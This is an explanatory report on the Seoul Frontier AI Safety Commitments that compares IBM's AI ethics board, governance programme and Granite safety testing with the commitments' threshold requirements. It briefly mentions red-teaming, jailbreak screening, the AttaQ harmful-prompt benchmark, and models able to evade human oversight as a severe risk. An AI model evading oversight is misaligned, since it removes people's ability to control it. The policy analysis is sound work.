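# IBM and Inflection AI under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

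## What the Seoul signatories promised and which models the promise covers

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, are voluntary promises about how companies develop and release their most advanced AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France would host in early 2025.

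Nine of the sixteen companies named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) are American: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The government called the sixteen "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", though Inflection, a start-up, had lost its leadership and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the announcement.

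Four more companies joined later. The UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the summit's dates, 10 and 11 February, as the deadline for the frameworks.

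By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies how to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. IBM and Inflection were not among the twelve. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Inflection with the signatories that have published nothing and notes that IBM has summarised the governance practices it already had.

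### The eight paragraphs

The full text has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five deal with managing risk, the sixth with accountability and the last two with transparency. AGORA, an archive of AI-governance documents, has the text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under paragraph I, signatories promise to assess a model's risks before they release it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. The assessments should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, as appropriate, test results from outsiders, such as independent evaluators or the government of the company's home country.

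Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, unless the company mitigates it, counts as intolerable. It does so with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government where appropriate. The company also explains how it arrived at the thresholds, gives specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and monitors how close its models have come. A closing note lets a company define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The signatories do not define "severe risks". For examples, the law firm Freshfields pointed to a separate statement that 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the summit's last day. That statement mentions models that help malicious actors acquire chemical or biological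 weapons, and models able to evade human oversight.

Under paragraph III, the company describes how it will choose and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Under paragraph IV, it sets out a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and it continues developing or deploying that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the document's strictest commitment, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

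Paragraphs V to VIII are softer. Signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments and to contribute to emerging standards (V). They also promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company, and to keep their internal governance under review (VI). They will report publicly on how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors, as appropriate (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the company's risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework (VIII). A company could therefore satisfy paragraph VIII by reporting that none of them take part.

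The signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices" that appears before the numbered paragraphs. A company can follow most of them without writing down a threshold. They include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

### What a safety framework contains

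Frontier safety frameworks existed before Seoul; METR dates the first to September 2023. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) define such a framework as a corporate policy that outlines a company's risk-management practices and justifies how they keep risk at an acceptable level. They look for four components: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and setting out who decides and who checks.

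Suppose a developer worries that its models could help amateurs attack infrastructure. It builds a realistic copy of a water utility's control network and recruits forty people with no security training, each of whom gets one attempt to break in with the model's help. Under its framework, the risk is intolerable unless mitigated if more than four of the forty (10%) succeed. One person succeeds with the current model, and the company releases it. Six succeed with the next model (15%), so the framework requires the company to lock the weights behind stronger security, train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks them, and repeat the test with forty new people. The company may release the model if two succeed this time, but not if five do. If nothing it tries brings the number down to four or fewer, it must stop developing the model.

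The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments". Few real ones are that precise. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk, which METR quotes, is met when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, but the threshold includes no number. Frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the report, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

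Some published frameworks also omit elements that paragraphs II and IV call for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's has none of these, but METR still counts it as published. The standard for having produced "a framework" has therefore been fairly low in practice, which matters when judging the signatories that produced none.

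### Which models, and therefore which companies

The commitments cover frontier AI, which the signatories define as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. In the next sentence, the signatories limit every mention of a model or system in the document to frontier AI. The commitments therefore don't cover a small language model built to summarise contracts, even if a signatory makes it.

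Because the definition is relative, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model, and an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier. The signatories did not specify which benchmark to use for the comparison, when to make it or who should make it. Companies have since used other thresholds. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, for example, covers a model only if it "exceeds" the most advanced existing models.

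The promise to publish comes at the top of the document, before the definition. The listed organisations "undertake to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly" and to demonstrate "how they have achieved this" by publishing a safety framework on severe risks in time for the French summit. The promise makes no exception for a company without a frontier model, and it can be read in two ways.

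On one reading, every signatory owed a framework, because all the listed organisations made the promise and a company can publish a document whatever models it has. The UK government summarised the deal this way, writing that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they had not already done so. Inflection seems to have expected to produce one, since its co-founder Reid Hoffman is quoted in the same press release as looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adopts this reading and counts eight of the twenty signatories as having "failed to honor their commitment". That count matches METR's list of twelve published frameworks only if IBM and Inflection are among the eight.

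A company below the frontier, meaning one whose best model does not match the most advanced existing ones, could also comply under this reading, because a safety framework is largely a plan for models that do not exist yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks template for such developers. Under the template, the company runs cheap benchmark tests to confirm that its models remain well behind the leading ones in general ability and in areas such as biology and hacking. Once a model passes any of the preset scores, stricter rules take effect, with fuller testing and conditions for halting.

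On the other reading, only signatories with frontier models committed to publishing a framework. The purpose of publishing is to demonstrate "this", which refers to the responsible development of frontier models, so a company without such models has nothing to demonstrate. Paragraphs I to IV also concern the risks of "a model or system", which the limiting sentence limits to frontier models or systems. A company without any would therefore be setting thresholds for products it does not make. The British summary also supports the first reading less than it appears to, because the frameworks that each company was to publish were to explain how it would measure the risks of "their frontier AI models".

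The February 2025 deadline is a problem for this second reading. If a company had no frontier model in May 2024 and no plans for one, its signature committed it to very little by the deadline, and it is odd that two governments announced it as a party. A defender could answer that the signature still promised a framework once the company trained a model that qualified. The first reading also has a problem, because it must treat the document's most explicit sentence about scope as irrelevant to the document's main deliverable. Later paraphrases do not settle which reading is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the promised frameworks as covering the signatories' "most capable models and systems", but every developer has a most capable model, even if it is far from the frontier.

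### Enforcement and withdrawal

No one is responsible for choosing between these readings. The signatories call the commitments voluntary, and the AGORA text contains no penalty for breaking them, no body to monitor them and no procedure for withdrawing. The only monitoring is the companies' own reporting under paragraph VII.

In the British government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Politico had reported that three of the four developers that agreed to pre-release testing at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, had yet to provide it. In light of that report, Computer Weekly asked the government's technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit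 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

Google's experience in 2025 suggests what can follow an alleged breach. A member of parliament asked the government whether Google had complied with the commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the reply, which appears on Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected "all signatories" to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. The following month, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing the model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). An open letter was about the strongest response available to them under the commitments. Google's models were plainly at the frontier, so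 the question of who the commitments cover never came up.

The document has only one provision for a signatory that changes course. Companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve", and a company that changes its approach promises to publish an update with its reasons. That covers a change in how a company keeps the promise. It is unclear whether it also covers a company that no longer builds the kind of model the promise is about. The update history on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has two entries, the first publication and the additions of February 2025, and no removals.

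Governments still treat the commitments as current. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, Dutch government's copy), the leaders of nine countries and the chief executives of nine companies cited them in November 2026 as part of the groundwork for further cooperation. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both the commitments and the declaration, while IBM and Inflection signed only the commitments.

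## IBM's February 2025 answer and its AI Ethics Board

When IBM signed the Seoul commitments, its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, gave the UK government a short statement for its press release. She wrote that "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" would let businesses and society benefit from AI, and that IBM was proud to continue its "international engagement". The statement does not mention severe risks, thresholds or a forthcoming framework. This omission is weak evidence of IBM's plans, since Meta and Cohere gave similarly general statements and both later published safety frameworks.

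IBM answered on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline, with a newsroom post of under a thousand words, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). In it, IBM claims only to be publishing "more details" about how its governance and culture support responsible AI and align with "the Seoul commitments' core objectives", although the subtitle, "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", sounds like the document the signatories had promised.

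The Seoul text does not use the phrase "core objectives". It groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes, the first of which is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Almost any company with a risk department could say that its governance aligns with that outcome. The specific promises are in the numbered paragraphs, and IBM does not go through them or claim to have carried them out. Its post does not use the words "severe", "threshold" or "intolerable", and it uses "frontier" only in the name of the commitments.

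Most of the post describes work that IBM was doing anyway. IBM summarises its guide to the responsible use of Granite, its family of openly licensed language models, and lists ten examples of open research and partnerships. The examples include methods for reducing bias, a technology-ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame and a standard for recording where data comes from. Several predate the Seoul summit, some by years.

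IBM also names three "cornerstones" of its approach: its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI and its AI Ethics Governance Framework. The framework is the internal system built around IBM's AI Ethics Board, but the post doesn't mention the board or identify who at IBM could stop a project.

### Who sits on the board and what reaches it

The board grew out of an informal group. Francesca Rossi joined IBM in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to start the work, according to Fortune (2021). IBM dates the board to 2019. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (Euronews, 2021), a Reuters report based on interviews with ethics chiefs at three technology companies, dates it to 2018, the year IBM announced its principles.

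In 2021 the board had about twenty members, all heads of departments, with Montgomery and Rossi as co-chairs. The members whom IBM (2024) quotes in a review of the board's first five years all work for IBM, and include executives for sustainability, workplace culture, product management and public policy, as well as a research fellow. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps to set what an IBM article on the governance framework calls the company's "risk tolerance". Signatories agreed in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments to write down and publish something close to a risk tolerance, but IBM has not published the one this committee helps to set.

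The board mainly reviews use cases, meaning proposals to apply some technology for a particular purpose and group of users. *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (Reed, 2024), published on a website that IBM owns, draws on a case study by the research firm Gartner to describe how proposals reach the board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who act as the first contact for ethical concerns. If someone raises an issue, the focal point assesses whether the proposal is likely to cause harm, who will use it and whether it violates anyone's rights. The focal point also checks it against privacy law, IBM's principles and earlier decisions, including a list of uses that always need the board's approval. The review of low-risk proposals ends there. For a higher-risk proposal, the unit completes a formal risk assessment and sends it to the board.

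The board can then approve the proposal, attach conditions or turn it down. IBM calls these conditions guardrails and chooses them after looking at the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could repurpose it for harm. A network of volunteer employees promotes the rules inside the company, and a project office helps set the board's agendas.

It is less clear how a model, as opposed to a use of one, comes before the board. IBM describes the board's remit as covering research, products and services, which would include Granite. *Granite trust, safety and security* says that Granite models go through "legal and ethical clearances", but not who grants them or what would lead to a refusal. The board may well review every major Granite release, but IBM's published accounts of the process don't describe it doing so.

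### The fever camera

The best-documented refusal is one Montgomery described to Reuters. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise its facial-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. The board declined, reasoning that manual checks would suffice and would intrude less on privacy because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. IBM later announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service.

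Under the process Reed describes, such a request would start with the business unit serving the client. The focal point there would see that the system processed the faces of people who had not chosen to be scanned, treat the case as higher-risk and forward it. Reuters does not report whether this request took that route, and the published descriptions of the process date from several years later. But the board did turn away a paying client, so it has real power over at least some of IBM's business.

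The board decided by comparing two ways of checking for fevers and choosing the less intrusive one. It did not need to know how capable the underlying model was, and would presumably have refused the proposal even if the model had been more capable. An assessment of severe risk, by contrast, starts with what a model could help anyone do, whether or not a client has proposed it.

IBM has also published reflections by board members on the board's work. Jon Lester, a vice president for human-resources technology, presented several proposals to the board before joining it. He took from the experience the principle that humans keep making the decisions about humans, with AI informing them.

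IBM has since renamed the AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board, though its November 2024 review still uses the old name. The new name fits the board's work, which had extended beyond AI for some time. The board was already discussing brain-computer implants in 2021, and IBM now mentions quantum computing when describing the board's mission. Betsy Greytok has replaced Montgomery as co-chair alongside Rossi. Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but allow faster driving. The strictest promise in the Seoul commitments is to stop, so the comparison is awkward for a signatory, although it reasonably describes product review in a large company.

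### The Integrated Governance Program

The board makes rules and decides hard cases. The Integrated Governance Program, which IBM built by expanding its privacy programme, applies the rules day to day. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* describes the Program's purpose as a complete view of the data and models the company builds and uses. AI leads in the business units run the Program using IBM's own governance software.

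According to IBM's *Building trust in AI*, staff use a company-wide workflow to assess models for potential risks, and software monitors models in use for fairness, quality and drift (changes in a model's behaviour or accuracy over time). The same programme handles privacy reviews, requests to use data and the ethics use cases. IBM also keeps an inventory of its AI systems and collects compliance information from the people responsible for them, as its Chief Privacy Office (2023) explained. When there is a new law, IBM can add its requirements to the workflow and check existing systems against them.

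This is a substantial administrative system, and many companies that have published safety frameworks may not have an equivalent. But fairness, quality and drift measure whether a product works properly and treats people equally, so a model could do well on all three and still give useful advice on attacking a power grid.

IBM could add a severe-risk rule without much difficulty because it already has the register, reviewers and committee to apply one. For example, it could require a test of how much each new Granite model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack. Staff would record the score in the workflow, and a score above a fixed limit would block the release until the board had ruled on it. IBM has not published such a test or limit.

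The Seoul commitments could fit in the programme's "AI Baseline", a set of common principles that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments. IBM does not specify which voluntary commitments it used.

### Paragraphs V to VIII

Ethics boards and governance programmes relate more to the second half of the Seoul text, which covers investment, accountability, transparency and outside involvement, than to the assessments and thresholds in paragraphs I to IV. IBM's record is much better on the second half, although each of the later paragraphs refers back to the earlier ones.

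**Investment (V).** IBM has documented many contributions to shared tools and standards. Its AI Risk Atlas, which grew out of a white paper by the board, is a free catalogue of more than 60 risks. In 2020 it donated toolkits for fairness, explainability and resistance to attack to the Linux Foundation, and in 2023 it co-founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development and had more than 140 member organisations by February 2025. IBM also invests internally. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes about 80 policies on how Granite should answer sensitive questions, and a team that generates new training data when tests reveal a gap. Paragraph V also mentions defining thresholds and assessing whether safeguards would keep a severe risk below them, but IBM does not document work on either.

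**Accountability (VI).** This is the best paragraph in IBM's answer. IBM has assigned roles from the senior committee down to the business units, and every employee takes annual training in AI ethics. Schellman, an outside firm, audited the management system for the Granite language models and certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) reports that the process took less than three months and produced "zero non-conformities". Another IBM post, *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework* (Le Hors and Leist), says "zero major non-conformities", which leaves room for minor ones.

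The certificate is good evidence that IBM has policies and procedures for Granite and that an outsider has examined them. Because the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, the certificate doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Under paragraph VI, IBM does not identify who would decide that a model had become too risky to keep developing. It also gives no budget or staff numbers for the board, so it is hard to judge whether the resources are "sufficient", as the paragraph requires.

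**Transparency (VII).** IBM discloses more than most of its competitors about how it builds its models, including the sources of its training data, and outside raters have credited it for this. But paragraph VII is about how companies are carrying out the commitments, and the February 2025 post is the closest IBM has come to reporting on that.

IBM is also much less open about the board than about Granite. In its five-year review, it gives the number of suppliers it has trained in technology ethics (more than 600) but not the number of use cases the board has reviewed, changed or refused. The facial-recognition refusal became public through a journalist's interviews. The paragraph's exception for commercial secrets would cover a client's name but probably not a yearly total. IBM may have told the US government more in private.

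**Outside involvement (VIII).** Besides the auditor, IBM has worked with external partners on red-teaming and offers up to $100,000 in rewards through the security company HackerOne. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* explains that invited researchers try to make Granite misbehave while Granite Guardian is running. Guardian is a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. IBM wants to test the models as businesses will use them, and sees little value in attacks that Guardian would block.

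That is the right test for a bank's customer-service assistant, but it reveals little about what happens when someone downloads Granite and runs it without Guardian, which the open licence allows. IBM also does not describe any role for governments, academics or civil society in judging severe risks or whether its approach to them is adequate. IBM could have answered "none" under paragraph VIII, which would have taken one sentence.

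The lack of outsiders on the board is an older complaint. Rights activists told Reuters in 2021 that companies should not make such decisions alone. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought that truly transparent and independent ethics committees could be the best solution, but added, "I don't think it's realistic". IBM and the other companies in the Reuters report replied that they would welcome clear regulation, as long as it was flexible.

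### IBM's reasons, and whether they answer a demand about severe risks

IBM did not write its February 2025 post to defend having no thresholds, so readers have to infer its reasons from how the post describes AI and from the policy IBM has argued for elsewhere.

One reason is that the risk of AI depends on its use. IBM calls this policy "precision regulation", and its slogan is to regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms. Montgomery argued for it before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Under this policy, the same language model needs little oversight when it summarises meeting minutes but a great deal when it screens job applicants. IBM also wants the law to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable, and it opposes a licensing system for AI.

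The view that risk depends on use seems right for most of the harms that IBM's board deals with. The fever camera was objectionable because of what the client wanted to do with it. The Seoul text also allows thresholds based on the setting of use. IBM could therefore have written a framework with that kind of threshold, naming the uses it would never support and the conditions under which it would withdraw a product. It already keeps an internal list of uses that need the board's approval. The belief that risk depends on use therefore doesn't justify having no thresholds.

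IBM's customers also count in its favour. It describes them as government and corporate entities in areas such as finance, telecommunications and healthcare. A hospital or bank has lawyers, a regulator and a contract with IBM, and is unlikely to carry out a biological attack. But anyone can download the Granite models, and Gauthier and Leist count more than 30 million downloads. The board was able to refuse the fever camera because the client had to ask, whereas someone can download Granite and use it to write malicious software without any focal point reviewing the plan.

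IBM's argument works better for the part of its business that deploys other companies' models. In August 2026, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI in the core operations of large organisations, including banks and governments, and to strengthen their cyber defences. OpenAI has published a safety framework and is responsible for testing its own models for severe risks, so IBM can concentrate on where the models are deployed and what they do there. This division of labour depends on the developer having done the testing, and IBM is the developer of Granite.

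The remaining reason is openness. IBM argues in the post that open models attract more scrutiny, which makes people more likely to find and fix vulnerabilities. This is plausible for ordinary flaws, and IBM helps outsiders look for them more than most developers do by publishing its data sources and safety tools. The argument is weaker for severe risks, because researchers may discover only after release that a model gives real help with a weapon. IBM could then publish a safer version, but it could not recall the copies people already have. That is a reason to test an open model more thoroughly before release, as paragraph I requires, and to decide in advance what result would prevent the release.

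IBM could make a better argument, which is that Granite is well below the frontier, so a malicious user gains little from it that stronger models don't already offer. Unlike the points about customers and openness, this would directly address severe risks, and IBM could support it with fairly cheap tests. IBM does not make this argument in the post or say whether it considers Granite to be frontier AI.

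### IBM's status in December 2026

In a March 2025 edition of its comparison of safety policies, METR (2025) mentioned in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. On its later list, METR does not count IBM's post as a safety framework. The later position is more accurate, because the post contains no thresholds and no procedure for a model that reaches one.

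As far as the public record shows, IBM had still not published a safety framework of the kind the Seoul commitments call for by December 2026. Its current governance page describes a "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework" of principles, education, tools and the Integrated Governance Program. Its Granite safety page, updated for the fifth generation of the models, covers a safety policy, red-teaming and the ISO certificate. Le Hors and Leist's "baseline framework" is about security in open-source AI projects. IBM often uses the word "framework", but none of these documents specifies what level of severe risk the company would refuse to accept.

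IBM has also not publicly explained why. In an article on the board's fifth anniversary, IBM discusses the growth of voluntary commitments and gives three examples: the European Commission's AI Pact, the Rome Call for AI Ethics and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The examples do not include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate document that IBM signed in May 2024. Under those commitments, a company that changes its approach should publish its reasons, though IBM could fairly answer that its approach never changed. IBM could also have stated in a paragraph that it had no frontier model and would publish a framework if it ever trained one. The other parties would then have known which reading of the commitments IBM was relying on.

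## What IBM's Granite documentation tests and leaves out

In its February 2025 post, IBM wrote little about how it tests its models and referred readers to its *Responsible Use Guide*, published with Granite 3.0 in October 2024. The guide is about twenty pages long and mainly for businesses that want to build products on Granite. It does not mention the Seoul commitments, which IBM had signed five months before publishing it. It gives the energy used to train each model but no safety scores.

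IBM gave more detail in a 2025 questionnaire for Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which rates AI developers on transparency and gave IBM 95 points out of 100. In its answers, published in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM describes a numerical safety threshold that every Granite model must reach before release. Neither the guide nor the February post mentions this threshold. But it applies to harmful or offensive answers from the model, whereas the Seoul commitments call for thresholds for severe risks.

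IBM mostly builds small models. The Granite 3.0 language models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). IBM trained them on more than 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 12 natural languages and 116 programming languages, and says the largest cost about $10 million (IBM 2024). In December 2026 the newest family was Granite 4.2, with models of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (IBM, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*).

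### From data to feedback

IBM divides its work on Granite into four steps, starting with data preparation. Staff record each dataset's source, owner and licence, and the dataset then goes through a legal and governance review that covers its sensitivity and IBM's planned use. Software removes duplicates, abusive language, malware in code, and text from websites known for pirated or harmful material. IBM mostly measures quality at this stage. For example, one filter drops documents that consist almost entirely of bullet points. The malware filter has the clearest connection to a severe risk, because it leaves the model fewer examples of malicious code to learn from. IBM does not list a filter for dangerous biology or chemistry.

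Training and alignment come next. IBM first trains a base model to continue text, then fine-tunes it on examples of instructions and good answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to favour the answers people prefer. Much of the safety training relies on synthetic data. Specialists write "seeds", each of which pairs a request with a suitable response, and software generates many more examples from them. The seeds cover seven areas:

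- malicious use, including illegal activities, violence and extremism
- security and operational risks
- sensitive and personal information
- discrimination
- societal risks such as propaganda and voter suppression
- conversations about mental health, self-harm and harm to children
- undesirable requests that involve images or other media

IBM runs small experiments to find the best mixture of general English, code, mathematics and safety data. It does not measure a model's risks before safety training, because it considers base models unsuitable for tests designed for finished models. Its figures therefore can't show how much safety training reduces those risks. This matters especially for the Granite Code models, because IBM also published their base versions.

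In the third step, evaluation and vulnerability screening, IBM tests versions of the model during training and runs a fuller set of tests at the end, covering harmfulness, robustness and privacy. Selected IBM employees and volunteers from across the company try to make the model misbehave. IBM also pays two outside firms, Robust Intelligence for automated attacks and HiddenLayer for manual attacks on its vision model. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it has no control over the firms' results, but the firms deliver them to IBM, and neither the guide nor IBM's answers to Stanford include them. More recently, IBM has used its own open-source software, ARES, to attack the language models with single prompts and with conversations that adapt to the model's replies. 26% of the model team works under the director of model safety.

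In the last step, feedback and improvement, IBM collects bug reports and requests from users and uses them in later versions. Community users mainly report faulty configuration files and trouble with chat templates, or ask for features such as more languages. IBM also has a policy for "critical misuse", meaning use of an open Granite model that leads to material real-world harm. Its examples are malicious misinformation and cyber operations backed by foreign states. IBM aims to respond within 48 hours, and senior executives decide whether the harm is material. The policy is one of the few places where IBM discusses cyberattacks carried out with Granite, and it covers only the response after an attack.

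### The AttaQ score

AttaQ is the main safety test for which IBM publishes Granite scores. It is a set of 1,402 questions that IBM's researchers wrote to draw out harmful answers. The questions fall into seven classes: deception, discrimination, harmful information, substance abuse, sexual content, personal information and violence. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), though IBM sometimes multiplies them by 100. IBM has published the questions with sample code, so anyone can repeat the test.

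Granite 3.0 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.81 (personal information) and 0.87 (deception) across the seven classes, with an average of about 0.85. The release threshold is an average of 0.8, and IBM told Stanford CRFM that a lower average "would hold the release until safety can be improved".

The margin has since narrowed for models of that size. IBM's product page, *Granite*, lists a score of 81.19 for Granite 4.1 8B, compared with 81.88 for the 3B model and 85.76 for the 30B model. If IBM has kept the same threshold and scoring method, the 8B model passed by little more than a point. IBM does not explain what a difference of a few points means in practice, so this is only weak evidence that the newer model is less safe.

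IBM's model card for Granite 4.2, *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), reports results on twenty benchmarks for coding, reasoning, following instructions and handling long documents, but none for safety, so there is no score to compare. IBM may well have run AttaQ before releasing the model, since it told Stanford that the threshold applies to any release.

An average can also hide a very bad score in one class. A model that scored 0.90 in six classes and 0.25 on violence would average 0.81 and pass. A minimum score for each class would prevent this.

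A bigger limitation for the Seoul commitments is that AttaQ tests how a model responds to harmful requests, not how much a determined person could achieve with its help. A model that refused all 1,402 questions should score very well, even if it could help someone break into a power company's network once they got past the refusals. A much weaker model could score poorly because it tried to answer, even though its instructions would be useless.

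### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

IBM's Risk Atlas lists more risks than AttaQ covers. It sorts them into four categories, according to whether they arise from a model's training data and other inputs, its use, its outputs, or non-technical matters such as governance. The entries are short. For example, IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI* (2025) describes language that could lead to physical harm and adds a sentence on why this is a concern. The research paper *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) also gives each risk an identifier, which lets software refer to it.

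An appendix to the guide applies the Atlas's labels to 39 risks, including biased training data, copyright infringement, carbon emissions and plagiarism. One is "dangerous use", for which IBM gives the example of making plans to develop weapons or malware. Another is running harmful code that a model has generated. Loss of human control is not on the list, and the entry under "human agency" concerns misinformation.

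Granite Guardian, IBM's screening model, has a narrower list. It checks for general harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training). It also checks whether an answer is relevant and faithful to the documents supplied with the question, and whether an AI agent has invented a function call (an instruction to another program). According to the research paper *Granite Guardian* (2024), the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a risk is present, and users can set their own probability cut-off for a risk. They can also define new risks, but have to test these themselves.

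Guardian has no category called "weapons", but a request for a bomb recipe would probably count as harm or violence, so Guardian could still flag it. Versions of Guardian hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a ranking of models that detect harmful content. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* attributes much of this performance to the training data, which people from diverse backgrounds helped to label. But these results measure how well Guardian recognises harmful text, not how dangerous Granite would be without it.

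Guardian's scores are also easy to confuse with AttaQ's. According to IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?*, customers should flag or restrict content with a risk score between 0.8 and 1.0, whereas IBM can release a model that scores 0.8 or more on AttaQ.

When Stanford CRFM asked which risks IBM considers while developing and evaluating Granite, IBM listed the seven AttaQ classes. Stanford's sample answer includes cybersecurity risks and bioweapons design. IBM still received the point because Stanford's index awards points for disclosure, regardless of whether the list is adequate.

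| Severe risk | In IBM's lists of risks | Named category in Guardian | Published test of Granite's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes, as an example of "dangerous use" | No | None |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, as malware and harmful code | No | None |
| Loss of human control | Not in the guide's list | No | None |

The missing cyber test matters more for Granite 4.2 than it did for the 2024 models. IBM now trains Granite to work as a coding agent, and measured a score of 57 for the 30B model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The skills needed to repair a program overlap with those needed to attack one. A score of 57 does not make a model dangerous, but IBM has published nothing about how well Granite can attack software.

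IBM came closest to explaining why it does not test Granite for severe risks when Stanford asked whether it could detect text written by Granite. IBM replied that it had no mechanism for this, "given Granite's focus on small language models used in lower-risk applications and tasks". The same reasoning might explain the lack of severe-risk testing, and it may be correct, but size is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

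### How this compares with paragraphs I to IV

For ordinary harms, IBM does most of what paragraph I requires. It assesses models during training and before release, and it brings in outsiders. The paragraph also mentions government evaluations, but IBM told Stanford that it does not coordinate evaluations of Granite with any government body or AI safety institute. This is defensible for a small model, since the institutes have limited time and stronger models to examine. The lack of any assessment of severe risk is harder to defend, because even a finding of negligible risk would have satisfied the paragraph.

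The AttaQ threshold looks a lot like what paragraph II describes. It is a public number that outsiders can check a model against, unlike most thresholds in the frontier developers' frameworks. But it applies to the wrong risks. Paragraph II also calls for an explanation and outside input, and IBM does not explain why it chose 0.8 or name any outsiders who advised on it.

Paragraph III covers mitigations. IBM filters its data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, offers Guardian as an extra layer, and controls access to the weights until release. These measures would all belong in a safety framework, but IBM has not connected them to a level of severe risk, so there is no way to judge whether they are sufficient.

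IBM's rule about holding a release is narrower than the halting promise in paragraph IV because it covers releasing a model but not continuing to develop it. IBM does not say what happens if more training fails to raise the score, though on a literal reading the model would stay unreleased. IBM says the ethics board reviews Granite's proposed features and capabilities and gives the developers feedback before release. This is more specific than IBM's general descriptions of the board's work, but it leaves unclear whether the board can block a model.

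### What happens after a bad score

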